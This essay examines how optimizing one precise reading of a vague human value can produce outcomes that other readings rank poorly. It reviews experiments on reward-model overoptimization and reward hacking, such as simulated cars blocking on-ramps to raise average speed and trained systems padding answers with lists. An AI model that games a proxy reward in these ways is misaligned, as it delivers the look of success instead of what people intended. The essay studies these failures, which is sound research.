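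Adding a very thin spike to human value at its lowest point produces such an objective. Suppose that human value is x, where x runs from 0 (the worst state) to 1. The objective is 0.995x everywhere except within 0.0005 of zero, where it climbs steeply to 1, so it is highest at the state people like least. (The full proof needs some minor adjustments.) If researchers sample states evenly, each sample has a one in 2,000 chance of landing on the spike, and anywhere else the objective differs from human value by at most 0.005. A thousand random checks would miss the spike about 61% of the time.

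Cross and colleagues call this kind of objective "not particularly natural" and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict check to be well aligned. As with their result on trade-offs, they prove that a bad objective exists but don't estimate how likely training is to produce it.

Checking the worst state directly rules out an objective that leads exactly there, but the spike could be at a neighbouring state that is almost as bad. For sharpenings, the settled connections that Fine describes can rule this out too. If an outcome is clearly terrible, then one that differs from it only by containing more suffering is also clearly terrible, and no admissible sharpening can rank it first.

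### The objection from inadmissibility

The same reasoning casts doubt on the idea that vagueness leads optimizers to terrible outcomes. Cross and colleagues illustrate a simpler version of their result with a railway junction that has two switches. An objective agrees with human values about three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The agreement is 75%, and it would be much higher in a network with more switches. But no admissible sharpening of "a well-run railway" could rank a crash first, because admissibility requires agreement on every clear case, however rare.

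Wright (2005), in *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following*, describes admissible sharpenings as including or excluding items whose status was previously indeterminate, though Wright has serious objections to the conception of vagueness behind this idea. So if a universe of drugged rats is clearly terrible, a value function that ranks it first isn't a sharpening of "good", because it has changed the status of a clear case. The designers gave the optimizer the wrong objective, which is ordinary misspecification and has nothing to do with vagueness.

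If the outcome isn't clearly terrible, v_s may be admissible, but then choosing it isn't clearly a disaster. Either way, vagueness doesn't seem to produce the frightening cases.

### Cases that usage never settled

One reply is that people's use of a word may not determine how it applies to outcomes they have never considered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss his example of an apparent cat that grows gigantic or comes back to life after dying. Nothing that speakers have said or done determines whether it is a cat. Similarly, "mother" was rarely unclear when the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology allowed these to be different women, ordinary usage no longer settled which was the mother.

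Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, because a more accurate rule can fix the boundary of "heap" but no rule can anticipate every strange case. Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition of vagueness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, seems broad enough to cover both. Peirce calls a statement vague if the speaker's habits of language leave open whether the speaker would have counted some possible state of affairs as allowed by the statement, had they thought of it.

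Shapiro's *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (2025) gives a clear mathematical example. Two principles have governed the idea of collections being the "same size": a part is smaller than the whole, and two collections are the same size if and only if their members can be paired off exactly. These principles never conflict for finite collections, so testing them on finite collections could not have revealed that they conflict for infinite ones. The even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, yet every whole number can be paired with its double. Mathematicians generally kept the pairing principle, although a consistent theory based on the part-whole principle also exists.

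Happiness machines could be a case of this kind. If so, a sharpening of "wellbeing" can rank them first without contradicting any clear case, and the objection that such a sharpening is inadmissible fails. But then the result is not clearly terrible, because it is terrible under some admissible sharpenings and wonderful under others.

The reply also has limits, because settled connections still hold for unfamiliar outcomes. For example, adding pointless suffering to a world of happiness machines makes it worse, just as it would an ordinary world.

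### Repugnance on both sides

Alexander finds extreme outcomes repugnant even when they fit one of his own moral principles perfectly. He compares his intuitions to an instruction to follow two train lines, the Red Line and the Green Line, together. This is impossible after West Oakland, where the lines split. Richmond, on the Red Line, and Warm Springs, on the Green Line, both feel awful to him because each is far from the other line.

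A commenter under the essay objects that someone without a real moral system should be indifferent to these outcomes, so the disgust must come from a system that rejects both. Another commenter, gjm, replies that a strong reaction isn't yet a moral judgment. People may react more strongly to the killing of cute animals, then decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. For some strange outcomes, they might have strong reactions but no considered judgment, or a judgment that changes with their mood.

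If gjm is right, an outcome can be repugnant and still be a borderline case. But if the repugnance expresses a considered judgment, it supports the objection. Suppose Alexander's settled principle is to follow both lines. Then stopping at West Oakland is better than either extreme by his own standard, and a value function that sends him to Richmond gets a clear case wrong. The reply is much weaker than it first appears, because it works only for reactions that people wouldn't endorse as verdicts.

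But stopping may not be an option. In Alexander's example, utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it becomes easy, the theory splits into versions that favour creating many people and versions that favour creating none, and he finds both awful. If the technology arrives anyway, we can no longer stay in the old situation, and both versions might be admissible ways of ranking the remaining options.

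### When admissibility is vague

It may also be unclear whether a sharpening is admissible. The sharpening that puts a constant weight of 0.7 on pleasure ranks a life of maximum pleasure and no autonomy above an ordinary one. If it is borderline whether that life is clearly worse, it is also borderline whether the sharpening is admissible. Optimizing with it would then be neither clearly a misspecification nor clearly a legitimate way to resolve the vagueness.

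This reply depends on whether "definitely good" can itself have borderline cases. Wright (2010) doubts that it can in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*. Even if it can, the reply doesn't support the most alarming claim, because the more clearly terrible an outcome is, the more clearly any sharpening that ranks it first is inadmissible. Vague admissibility blurs the line between vagueness and misspecification, but it doesn't allow a clearly admissible sharpening to rank a clear disaster first.

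The objection is correct that the result is misspecification, but that doesn't help a designer find the mistake beforehand. A designer who tests v_s only on familiar lives can't tell whether it is admissible, because the clear case it breaks may be an outcome nobody has thought to describe.

### The version that survives

The curse still applies to borderline cases. A powerful optimizer may choose an outcome that is extraordinarily good under v_s and far worse than the status quo under v_t, if no clear case or settled connection rules it out. It may choose this outcome over others that are better than the status quo under every admissible sharpening. This does not settle whether the choice is wrong.

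In the example with x and x − 0.01x³, suppose that the admissible sharpenings are all the functions x − kx³ with k between 0 and 0.01, and that the status quo is x = 1. Every life between x = 1 and about x = 9.4 is better than the status quo under all of them. Maximizing v_s, where k is 0, still leads to x = 20, which is worth −60 under v_t, where k is 0.01.

This requires that people have no clear view about x = 20. Suppose instead that, once somebody describes such a life, everyone agrees that it is worse than the status quo. Sharpenings with k below about 0.0024 are then inadmissible. If the optimizer uses the lowest remaining k, it chooses about x = 11.8, which is worth roughly −5 under v_t, so this one clear judgment removes most of the loss. If people also agree that x = 12 is worse than the status quo, k must be at least 0.0064. The most extreme choice is then about x = 7.2, which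 is worth 3.4 under v_t and is better than the status quo under every remaining sharpening.

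## Experiments that optimize one reward function and score by another

The examples so far show that maximizing one sharpening can produce bad results by another, but not how often this happens. The closest measurements come from machine learning, where researchers optimize a system for one reward function and then score its behaviour by another. Most of these experiments treat the scoring function as the truth and the optimized one as a proxy for it, so the results are only indirect evidence about vague values.

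### Why the other reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. It describes a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function is a list of weights, much as v_s and v_t are weights on pleasure and autonomy. The achievable frequencies form a region with flat sides.

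In these experiments, the distance between two reward functions is the angle between their lists of weights, after removing any part that can't affect which policies are better. The angle is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. It doesn't depend on either function's units, so the functions don't need a common scale.

Suppose an optimizer always moves in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the other reward fastest, the other reward also rises at first. Eventually the optimizer reaches a side of the feasible region and has to move along it, which may lower the other reward.

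The lives with x + y ≤ 1 form a region of this kind. The angle between v_s (weight 0.7 on pleasure) and v_t (weight 0.3) is about 44°. Starting from a poor life at (0.2, 0.2), an optimizer for v_s adds 7 units of pleasure for every 3 of autonomy until it reaches the frontier at (0.62, 0.38). It then moves along the frontier to (1, 0). The value under v_t rises from 0.20 to 0.45 when the optimizer reaches the frontier, then falls to 0.30.

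To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues built grids, trees and randomly connected worlds with up to 512 states. In each one they drew two random reward functions and mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies at various angles to the function used for scoring. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the score ended below its peak. Falls tended to be larger when the angle was wider.

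The drop is measured from the peak, so the 19.3% isn't the frequency of losses against the status quo. In the example above, v_t falls by 0.15 from its peak, but the final life is still better than the starting one. The regret is at least as large as the drop, because the best available policy is at least as good as the peak. The 19.3% also depends on how the reward functions were sampled, and they didn't have to agree on any clear cases.

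### Stopping while every nearby reward still gains

If the designer knows that the two functions are at most an angle θ apart, the same geometry gives a stopping rule. The optimizer divides its current gain per unit of distance by the gain it would make without a boundary in the way, and stops when this ratio falls below sin θ. Until then, it moves in a direction less than 90° from every reward function within θ of the one it optimizes, so all of them are still rising.

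In the example, the ratio is 1 until the optimizer reaches the frontier and 0.37 afterwards, which is below sin 44° (about 0.69), so the rule stops the optimizer at (0.62, 0.38). That life is worth between 0.45 and 0.55 across the admissible weights, compared with 0.40 for the earlier status quo of (0.4, 0.4). If the lowest admissible weight on pleasure were 0.55 instead of 0.3, θ would be 16° and the optimizer would continue to (1, 0), which would then score highest at every admissible weight.

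The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The losses were uneven. In the randomly connected worlds, the average loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%.

Karwowski and colleagues attribute the lost reward to the rule's pessimism. At the stopping point, going further would almost always lower just one of the reward functions within θ, while most of the others would still rise. For a vague value, this means giving up changes that are better on most sharpenings because they are worse on one. The rule also guards against losses on functions that no one would call admissible. A 44° range around v_s includes functions that give autonomy negative weight, and in a world with more dimensions, including such functions could stop the optimizer sooner than the admissible sharpenings alone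 would.

### Gold rewards and learned proxies

With language models, the optimized reward function is usually a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set up the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, and optimized outputs against the proxies. They could then score any output with the gold model, without further human labour.

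The gold score rose and then fell. For *best-of-n* sampling, where the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers and then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. It implies that the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. This can require a lot of extra search. If the peak came at 19 answers, for example, the gold score would return to its starting value only at about 8,100.

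If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, more optimization would never lower the gold score, as in the normal model of two sharpenings. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop in gold score to extremal failure, where optimized outputs differ from those the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both reduced the problem, as one would expect if the proxy is a poor estimate of a definite target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a theory in which the whole curve and its turning point depend on the number of comparisons. But more comparisons wouldn't bring v_s closer to v_t. Vagueness would be part of any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their setup leaves out.

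### Reward models that fit the same data

A set of reward models trained on the same data is somewhat closer to a set of sharpenings, because all of them fit the known cases about equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 such models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. The models in each set differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. They had almost the same accuracy on new examples similar to the training data. For summarizing Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

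They then let one model choose the best of n summaries and had the others score its choice. The table gives results for the largest summarization models with different pretraining seeds. Gains are relative to a single unselected summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Gain by the chooser's own score | Gain by other models' scores | Share of the gain | Chance that two models choose the same summary |
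| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 76% | 78% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.13 | 76% | 50% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 76% | 26% |

The constant share matches the normal model with a correlation r of about 0.76. In that model, two sharpenings pick the same one of two options with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the observed agreement of 78% implies a similar r of about 0.77. The models usually chose different summaries from a set of 64, but each scored the others' choices much higher than average.

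Reinforcement learning changes the outputs much more than choosing among 64 of them, and its results were worse. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained systems with a larger reward model. When they optimized against one of the smallest reward models, the score for summaries rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as they weakened the KL penalty, then fell to −1.78. With one of the largest, it rose from −0.74 to 1.73 without falling. On familiar examples, the smallest models were less accurate by under six percentage points, and using one of them to choose the best of 64 summaries had still improved the results. So neither accuracy on ordinary outputs nor good results from mild optimization showed that strong optimization would be safe. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several later studies in which reward models that scored higher on evaluations also did not reliably produce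 better systems when used for training.

### Combining the models

Different reward models make different errors, so one remedy is to optimize a combination of models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used sets of five models in an experiment modelled on Gao's. They tried the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, combining models improved the final gold score by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, optimizing the average still eventually lowered the gold score, but the two more cautious methods didn't. In reinforcement learning, these methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced performance.

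Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits. The best of 64 summaries, as scored by a single large reward model, beat the original system's summary 85.3% of the time. Selecting by the average score of five models raised this to 90.0% when the models had different pretraining seeds, but only to 87.3% when they shared one.

They also found errors that combining the models could not remove, because all the models made them. Systems trained to be helpful began writing about half of their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

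*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this with a theorem. As the number of reward models in a set grows, optimizing their average converges to optimizing the average of all such models, so errors that are independent across models cancel out, but errors the models share remain.

Shared errors make it harder to treat these models as sharpenings. An outcome that every admissible sharpening favours is determinately good, but reward models may all favour a list because they have made the same mistake. Their disagreements are also unreliable, because two models that differ only in their random seeds don't represent two reasonable views of what makes a summary good.

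### Proxies that are good under ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied larger differences between objectives. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true one under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call the proxy hackable if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. This is a stricter test than whether true reward falls from its peak during optimization.

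All five proxies failed. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true reward was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and each row has its own units.

| Environment | Base policy | After optimizing the proxy | After optimizing the proxy with a penalty |
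| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty in the last column grows with the χ² divergence, which measures how far the system's states and actions have moved from those of the base policy and rises steeply for very unusual ones. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the true reward can't fall below the base policy's if the proxy's improvement, in standard deviations, is at least

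√((1 − r²) × χ²)

where r is the correlation under the base policy. At a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 4, an improvement of 0.87 is enough. This gives a guarantee even when the correlation breaks down elsewhere. But the table uses the strength of penalty that gave the highest true reward, and someone without access to the true reward couldn't choose it that way.

Five failures out of five don't suggest that most proxies fail, because the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators came from earlier work on reward hacking and the tomato world was designed to test for it. The two reward functions in each experiment also differ more crudely than two sharpenings of a vague value would. For instance, the pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and few people would regard permanently blocked on-ramps as a borderline case of good traffic control.

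### Different judges, raters and moral theories

By 2026, many developers were using language models as judges to mark answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using one judge's marks as the reward, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same answers by the same rubrics. The reference score requires a unanimous verdict from these three, which resembles requiring an answer to be good under every sharpening of a vague value.

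A unanimous panel would be stricter than a single judge even before any training. If three judges each independently passed a borderline criterion 80% of the time, all three would pass it only 51% of the time. How much the gap between the panel's and the single judge's scores grows during training is therefore better evidence than its size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this kind of growth by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the system every 20 training steps. Neither the panel nor this method distinguishes a judge's mistakes from reasonable disagreement about what a criterion means.

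Reward models trained on different people's preferences are a better stand-in for different readings of a value. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which one reward model guided a system's outputs and another, trained on a different set of human preferences, scored them. The researchers also measured how often the models disagreed about pairs of answers to 300 prompts. Where one model produced smaller gains under another's scoring, they attribute this to the greater mismatch between the two models' preferences. But the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so the mismatch may not come from different readings of "good".

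For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of one pool of answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Within each pair, the models' toxicity and emotional awareness differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. This shows that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how a model trained on one group's ratings would score by the other group's standard. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so a group's average isn't obviously one coherent way of making "toxic"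 precise.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) came closer to scoring each reading by the others. They took 680 moral dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. For each dilemma, they had Claude Sonnet 4 pick the action favoured by utilitarianism, by deontology (an ethics of duties) and by virtue ethics. They then trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, to follow a chosen theory and measured its alignment with all three. On new dilemmas, utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score by 0.757, and deontological training raised the deontological score by 0.450.

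We can't tell from these figures whether the raw scores for the other theories fell. An and Du convert the three raw scores into shares that sum to 1, so when one share rises by 0.757, the other two must fall by a total of 0.757. The raw scores could all have risen. For example, if they rise from 0.5 each to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the conversion formula uses a temperature of 0.1, the two smaller shares each drop from 0.33 to 0.05, even though the model now follows those theories more often.

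The dilemmas themselves suggest less conflict between the theories. Utilitarian choices had a correlation of 0.66 with those of one of the other theories, which implies that a perfectly utilitarian model would agree with that theory in over 80% of the test dilemmas. But an optimizer choosing between two actions has very little room to find an extreme one.

### A direct test

A direct test would start with one vague value, such as "a helpful answer", and several exact readings of it. One reading might favour what the user asked for, and another what the user would endorse a month later. A panel would check each reading against a list of clear cases and reject any reading that gave the wrong verdict on a case. Raters would then compare the same pairs of answers under each reading, and researchers would train several reward models per reading on these comparisons, using different pretraining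 seeds. They would optimize a system against each reward model, first mildly and then strongly, and score every system by all the reward models.

With three readings and five seeds, there would be 15 reward models. Scoring each model's system with every other model would give 210 scores. Sixty of these would be between models of the same reading and would show how much disagreement comes from estimation error alone. The other 150 would also include the effect of the different readings. The same-reading baseline matters because models trained on the same data missed 24% of each other's gains in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. If models of the same reading shared 76% of the gain and models of different readings shared only 60%, the correlation between the readings themselves would be 0.60/0.76, or about 0.79, under the normal model.

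Comparing each optimized system with the original would show whether it had become worse, and comparing it with the system optimized for the scoring reading would estimate the regret. Human raters would also have to judge the final outputs under each reading, because reward models can share errors. An output that all the raters found terrible would be evidence against the reward model or the reading.

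As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, but one earlier project had many of the necessary parts. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes five language models, each trained with a reward for a different moral value and tested on 5,000 questions for how well it followed that value. Scoring each model by the other four rewards would add 20 comparisons without further training, although the rewards represent different moral values rather than more precise versions of the same value.

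## Whether it is wrong to choose what only one sharpening calls best

The option an optimizer chooses can be best under one admissible sharpening of human values and worse than the status quo under another. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing it is a mistake, partly because they disagree about what vagueness is.

We can test their answers on the example of pleasure and autonomy. Suppose a person can keep the ordinary life, which scores 5 on both, or an optimizer can give them one of two other lives. As before, the weight on pleasure is between 0.3 and 0.7, with v_s using 0.7 and v_t using 0.3.

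| Life (pleasure, autonomy) | Value under v_s | Value under v_t | Share of admissible weights at which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 5), the ordinary life | 5 | 5 | none |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 68% |
| (9, 2) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 32% |

An optimizer that maximizes v_s picks (9, 2). That life is better than the ordinary one only at weights above about 0.43, and better than (6, 6) only above about 0.57. Assume no clear case makes v_s inadmissible.

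### Is anything lost?

Suppose first that epistemicism is right, that every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely to be the correct one, and that the designers guess by drawing a weight at random from the same range. They pick (9, 2) only when their guess is above 0.57. They then expect it to be worth 6.45 on average, but its true value averages 5.5. This is the original optimizer's curse, because the designers choose (9, 2) only when their guess gives it a high value. Smith and Winkler's remedy also works here. Designers who average over the possible weights expect 5.5 from (9, 2) and 6 from (6, 6), so they pick (6, 6).

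Averaging treats uncertainty about the weight like uncertainty about facts. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. For example, someone might know exactly what would happen to a person in a simulation of their perfect life, but not how good that life would be. Williams thinks that what a person ought to do depends on averaging over uncertain facts, but not over uncertain values. If the correct weight is a question of value, the designers ought to act on the correct weight, and they can't find out what it is. Williams leans towards treating this kind of uncertainty as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

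Williams also doubts that the best-known version of epistemicism fits moral words. According to Timothy Williamson, "red" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, because tiny changes in how people use the word would move it. But the meanings of moral words don't seem to shift so easily. In a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, two communities both use "permissible" to guide action and assign blame, but one applies it by a consequentialist standard and the other by a Kantian one. Visitors would conclude that the communities disagree about what is permissible, rather than mean different things by the word.

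For a supervaluationist, "the optimizer's choice lost something" is neither true nor false, because it is true at weights below 0.57, where (6, 6) is better, and false at higher ones. A narrower complaint still holds if the designers report that the life is worth 6.9, because that figure is too high at every admissible weight except 0.7.

It is less clear what a supervaluationist should choose. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani discusses this question for vague degrees of belief, and the same options exist for vague values. The simplest approach applies the usual rule, "choose the best option", within each sharpening. It is then indeterminate whether picking (9, 2) is rational, and the same is true of (6, 6). Mahtani regards this as a problem, because it seems that every decision should have at least one determinately rational option. A supervaluationist can avoid the problem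 with a rule about the sharpenings themselves, such as permitting any option that is best under at least one of them.

How much a borderline case is worth can also depend on which theory of vagueness is right. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird that values a situation by the number of blue things in it. The bird can make one clearly blue object or two borderline blue ones. Suppose an object counts if it is true that it is blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two borderline objects count for nothing and the bird should make the clearly blue one. If borderline claims are both true and false, as some philosophers hold, both borderline objects count and the bird should make them. If truth comes in degrees, the clearly blue object adds 1. Two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2 and are the better choice, but two that are blue to degree 0.4 add only 0.8.

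An optimizer told to create as many good lives as possible would face a similar choice between one clearly good life and two borderline ones. Williams doesn't think this approach extends naturally to cases where it is vague how to weigh different goods.

A degree theorist can still handle those cases by looking at the verdicts. If all the admissible weights count equally, (9, 2) is better than the ordinary life to degree 0.68 but best only to degree 0.32. Williams suggests that a degree theorist should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. If only the best option is permissible, that option is (6, 6).

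But this rule ignores how much better or worse an option is. Suppose (5.1, 5.1) replaces (6, 6). Then (9, 2) is best to degree 0.64, so the rule selects it. Yet (9, 2) is worse than the ordinary life at 32% of the admissible weights, while (5.1, 5.1) is better than the ordinary life at all of them.

Other philosophers would compare the choice to one between goods that have no common measure. Williams borrows an example in which someone can give a bag of goods to a charity for homeless people or to one for the arts. John Broome thinks such choices are hard because it is indeterminate how much art is worth a night of someone sleeping rough. Ruth Chang thinks the options can instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

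Chang points out that a small improvement doesn't settle these choices. If the two charities were equally good, an extra penny for one should decide the matter, but it doesn't. The same is true of the two lives. Raising the pleasure in (9, 2) to 9.1 makes that life better than it was, but it is still better than (6, 6) at some weights and worse at others. An epistemicist who averages over the weights can't easily explain this, because a small improvement would break any tie between the averages.

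If (9, 2) and (6, 6) are on a par, then it is false that either is better, and a person who picks one does not give up a better option. For Broome, as for the supervaluationist, it is indeterminate whether the person gives up a better option. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams defends Broome's approach and argues that the features Chang identifies also appear in choices with indeterminacy but no conflict of values.

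### The case for permission

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) gives the most developed defence of acting on a single sharpening. In its main example, Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Alpha and Omega are the same person. Alpha cares only about Alpha, and can invest a small sum now so that Omega will be rich.

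If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If Alpha is not Omega, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90, because investing means giving up a last party for a stranger's benefit. Each act is best on one sharpening, and Alpha is permitted to do either.

Williams's main argument is that nobody can object from a neutral position. Someone who says that Alpha should have refused assumes that Alpha isn't Omega, which is just as groundless as Alpha's assumption that they are the same person. Similarly, a critic who says that (9, 2) is worse than (6, 6) must use a weight below 0.57, and the optimizer's designers can reply that their own weight is equally admissible.

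Isaac Levi's decision theory also permits more than one valuation, though it addresses ordinary indecision as well as vagueness. Williams explains that Levi represents an undecided person by a set of belief states and valuations, and counts an option as admissible if it is best by at least one of them. A second test favours the admissible option with the best worst case. Williams suggests that a choice that fails this test could be reckless without being impermissible. On that reading, designers who choose (9, 2) may be reckless, but they do nothing impermissible.

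A short proof also gives the permissive view some support. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every admissible sharpening and better under at least one. If x is the only best option under an admissible sharpening v_s, then every other option is worse than x under v_s, so none of them dominates x.

The proof holds without a common scale and however bad x is under v_t. A rule that forbids only dominated options therefore never forbids an option that is uniquely best under some sharpening. If the autonomy in (9, 2) were lowered from 2 to 0, that life would be worth 6.3 under v_s and only 2.7 under v_t, and the rule would still permit it.

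The word "only" in the proof matters. *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) describes Alice, who enters a machine like Alpha's. She can choose to have the person who comes out receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch Alice's brother receive $100,000. Alice cares about her own money. She also values her brother's money if she has to watch him get it, but otherwise would prefer him to be poor.

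If she is the person who comes out, the gift to her brother is best and the $1 is worst. If she isn't, the $20,000 and the $1 are equally good, because she doesn't care about a stranger's money, and both are better than the gift. So the $1 is tied for best on one sharpening, but choosing it would be absurd because the $20,000 dominates it.

An optimizer could make the same mistake. A life with pleasure 6 and autonomy 9 is worth 6.9 under v_s, the same as (9, 2), and is better at every lower weight on pleasure. If both are available, an optimizer that uses only v_s could choose (9, 2). Its designers could prevent this by using the other sharpenings to break ties.

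Alice's case also weakens the argument from neutral criticism. As Bales points out, a critic can object to the $1 without favouring either sharpening, by comparing the options across both. The same kind of criticism might apply to (9, 2). A critic could say that the designers passed over a life that was better than the ordinary one at every weight and chose one that was better only at some. Defenders of the permissive view can deny that this is a good reason to object, but they can't say that the objection depends on a groundless choice of weight, because the comparison holds whichever weight the critic prefers.

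### Sticking to one sharpening

If people may act on any sharpening, they can end up with a worse outcome by acting on different ones at different times. Suppose designers start with (6, 6), use v_s to exchange it for (9, 2), and later use v_t to exchange that for (5.5, 5.5). Each exchange is an improvement under the sharpening they use at the time, but the final life is worse than the first at every weight.

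Williams addresses this by removing sharpenings from consideration as a person acts. Choosing (9, 2) over (6, 6) removes every weight below 0.57. Since (5.5, 5.5) is better than (9, 2) only at weights below 0.5, the second exchange is no longer permissible. On a stronger interpretation, the person has made an arbitrary but lasting decision about an indeterminate question.

An optimizer with a fixed sharpening meets this requirement automatically. So if the permissive view is right, it does better in this respect than people who change their standards with their mood.

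*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* defends the view that no requirement of rationality is essentially about how a person's attitudes fit together over time. On this view, the designers' earlier use of v_s is not in itself a reason to keep using it. The paper objects to Williams's theory and draws instead on ethical theories about values that can't be compared.

### What the permissive view forbids

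A rule that permits only what some sharpening ranks first also excludes many compromises. Suppose the alternatives to the ordinary life are (9, 2), (2, 9), and a compromise, (5.4, 5.4). The compromise is better than the ordinary life at every weight. But (9, 2) beats the compromise at weights above 0.49, and (2, 9) beats it at weights below 0.51, so the compromise is not best at any weight. The rule therefore permits either extreme and forbids the only life in the set that is determinately better than the ordinary one.

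Williams accepts this consequence and says the theory rules out hedging. In one example, a patient is on the borderline between life and death. Giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead, and giving excellent but expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive. Giving mediocre, cheap treatment is best in neither case, so the theory excludes it.

Under ordinary uncertainty, refusing an option because it is certainly not the best can be disastrous. In an example by Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs. The first partly cures the patient. Of the other two, one cures the patient completely and the other is fatal, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor should give the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best.

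Bales treats the corresponding question about indeterminacy as open. If a determinately impermissible option can never be worth choosing, and only the best option is permissible, then the compromise is not worth choosing. If choosing under indeterminacy resembles choosing under uncertainty, then the compromise may be sensible because it avoids the worst outcome under each sharpening. The rule that forbids only dominated options permits the compromise, since no other life in the set dominates (5.4, 5.4). It also permits both extremes, and forbids only keeping the ordinary life.

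### Caring about every sharpening

Choosing (9, 2) may be wrong because a person who wants someone to have a good life may care about every admissible sharpening of "good", not just one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers can't resolve a borderline case just by deciding what they mean. Someone who declares that "child" means anyone under 18 has adopted a special use of the word. Similarly, designers who fix the weight at 0.7 may have replaced the original value with a more exact one that nobody held.

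But caring about every sharpening doesn't by itself exclude (9, 2). Caring in a weak sense only requires designers to reject dominated options, and nothing dominates (9, 2). To exclude it, they also need a principle that lets the loss under v_t outweigh the gain under v_s. Compared with (6, 6), (9, 2) is 0.9 better under v_s and 1.9 worse under v_t, so a rule that weighted the two sharpenings equally would reject it. But a defender of the permissive view can refuse to adopt a rule for combining sharpenings, just as someone who can't decide between the beach and the mountains needn't want a holiday that is half of each.

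### Preferring what is determinately good

A more modest principle is to choose a determinately good option when there is one, where "good" can mean better than the status quo. This excludes (9, 2) in the first example, because (6, 6) is available and is better than the ordinary life at every weight.

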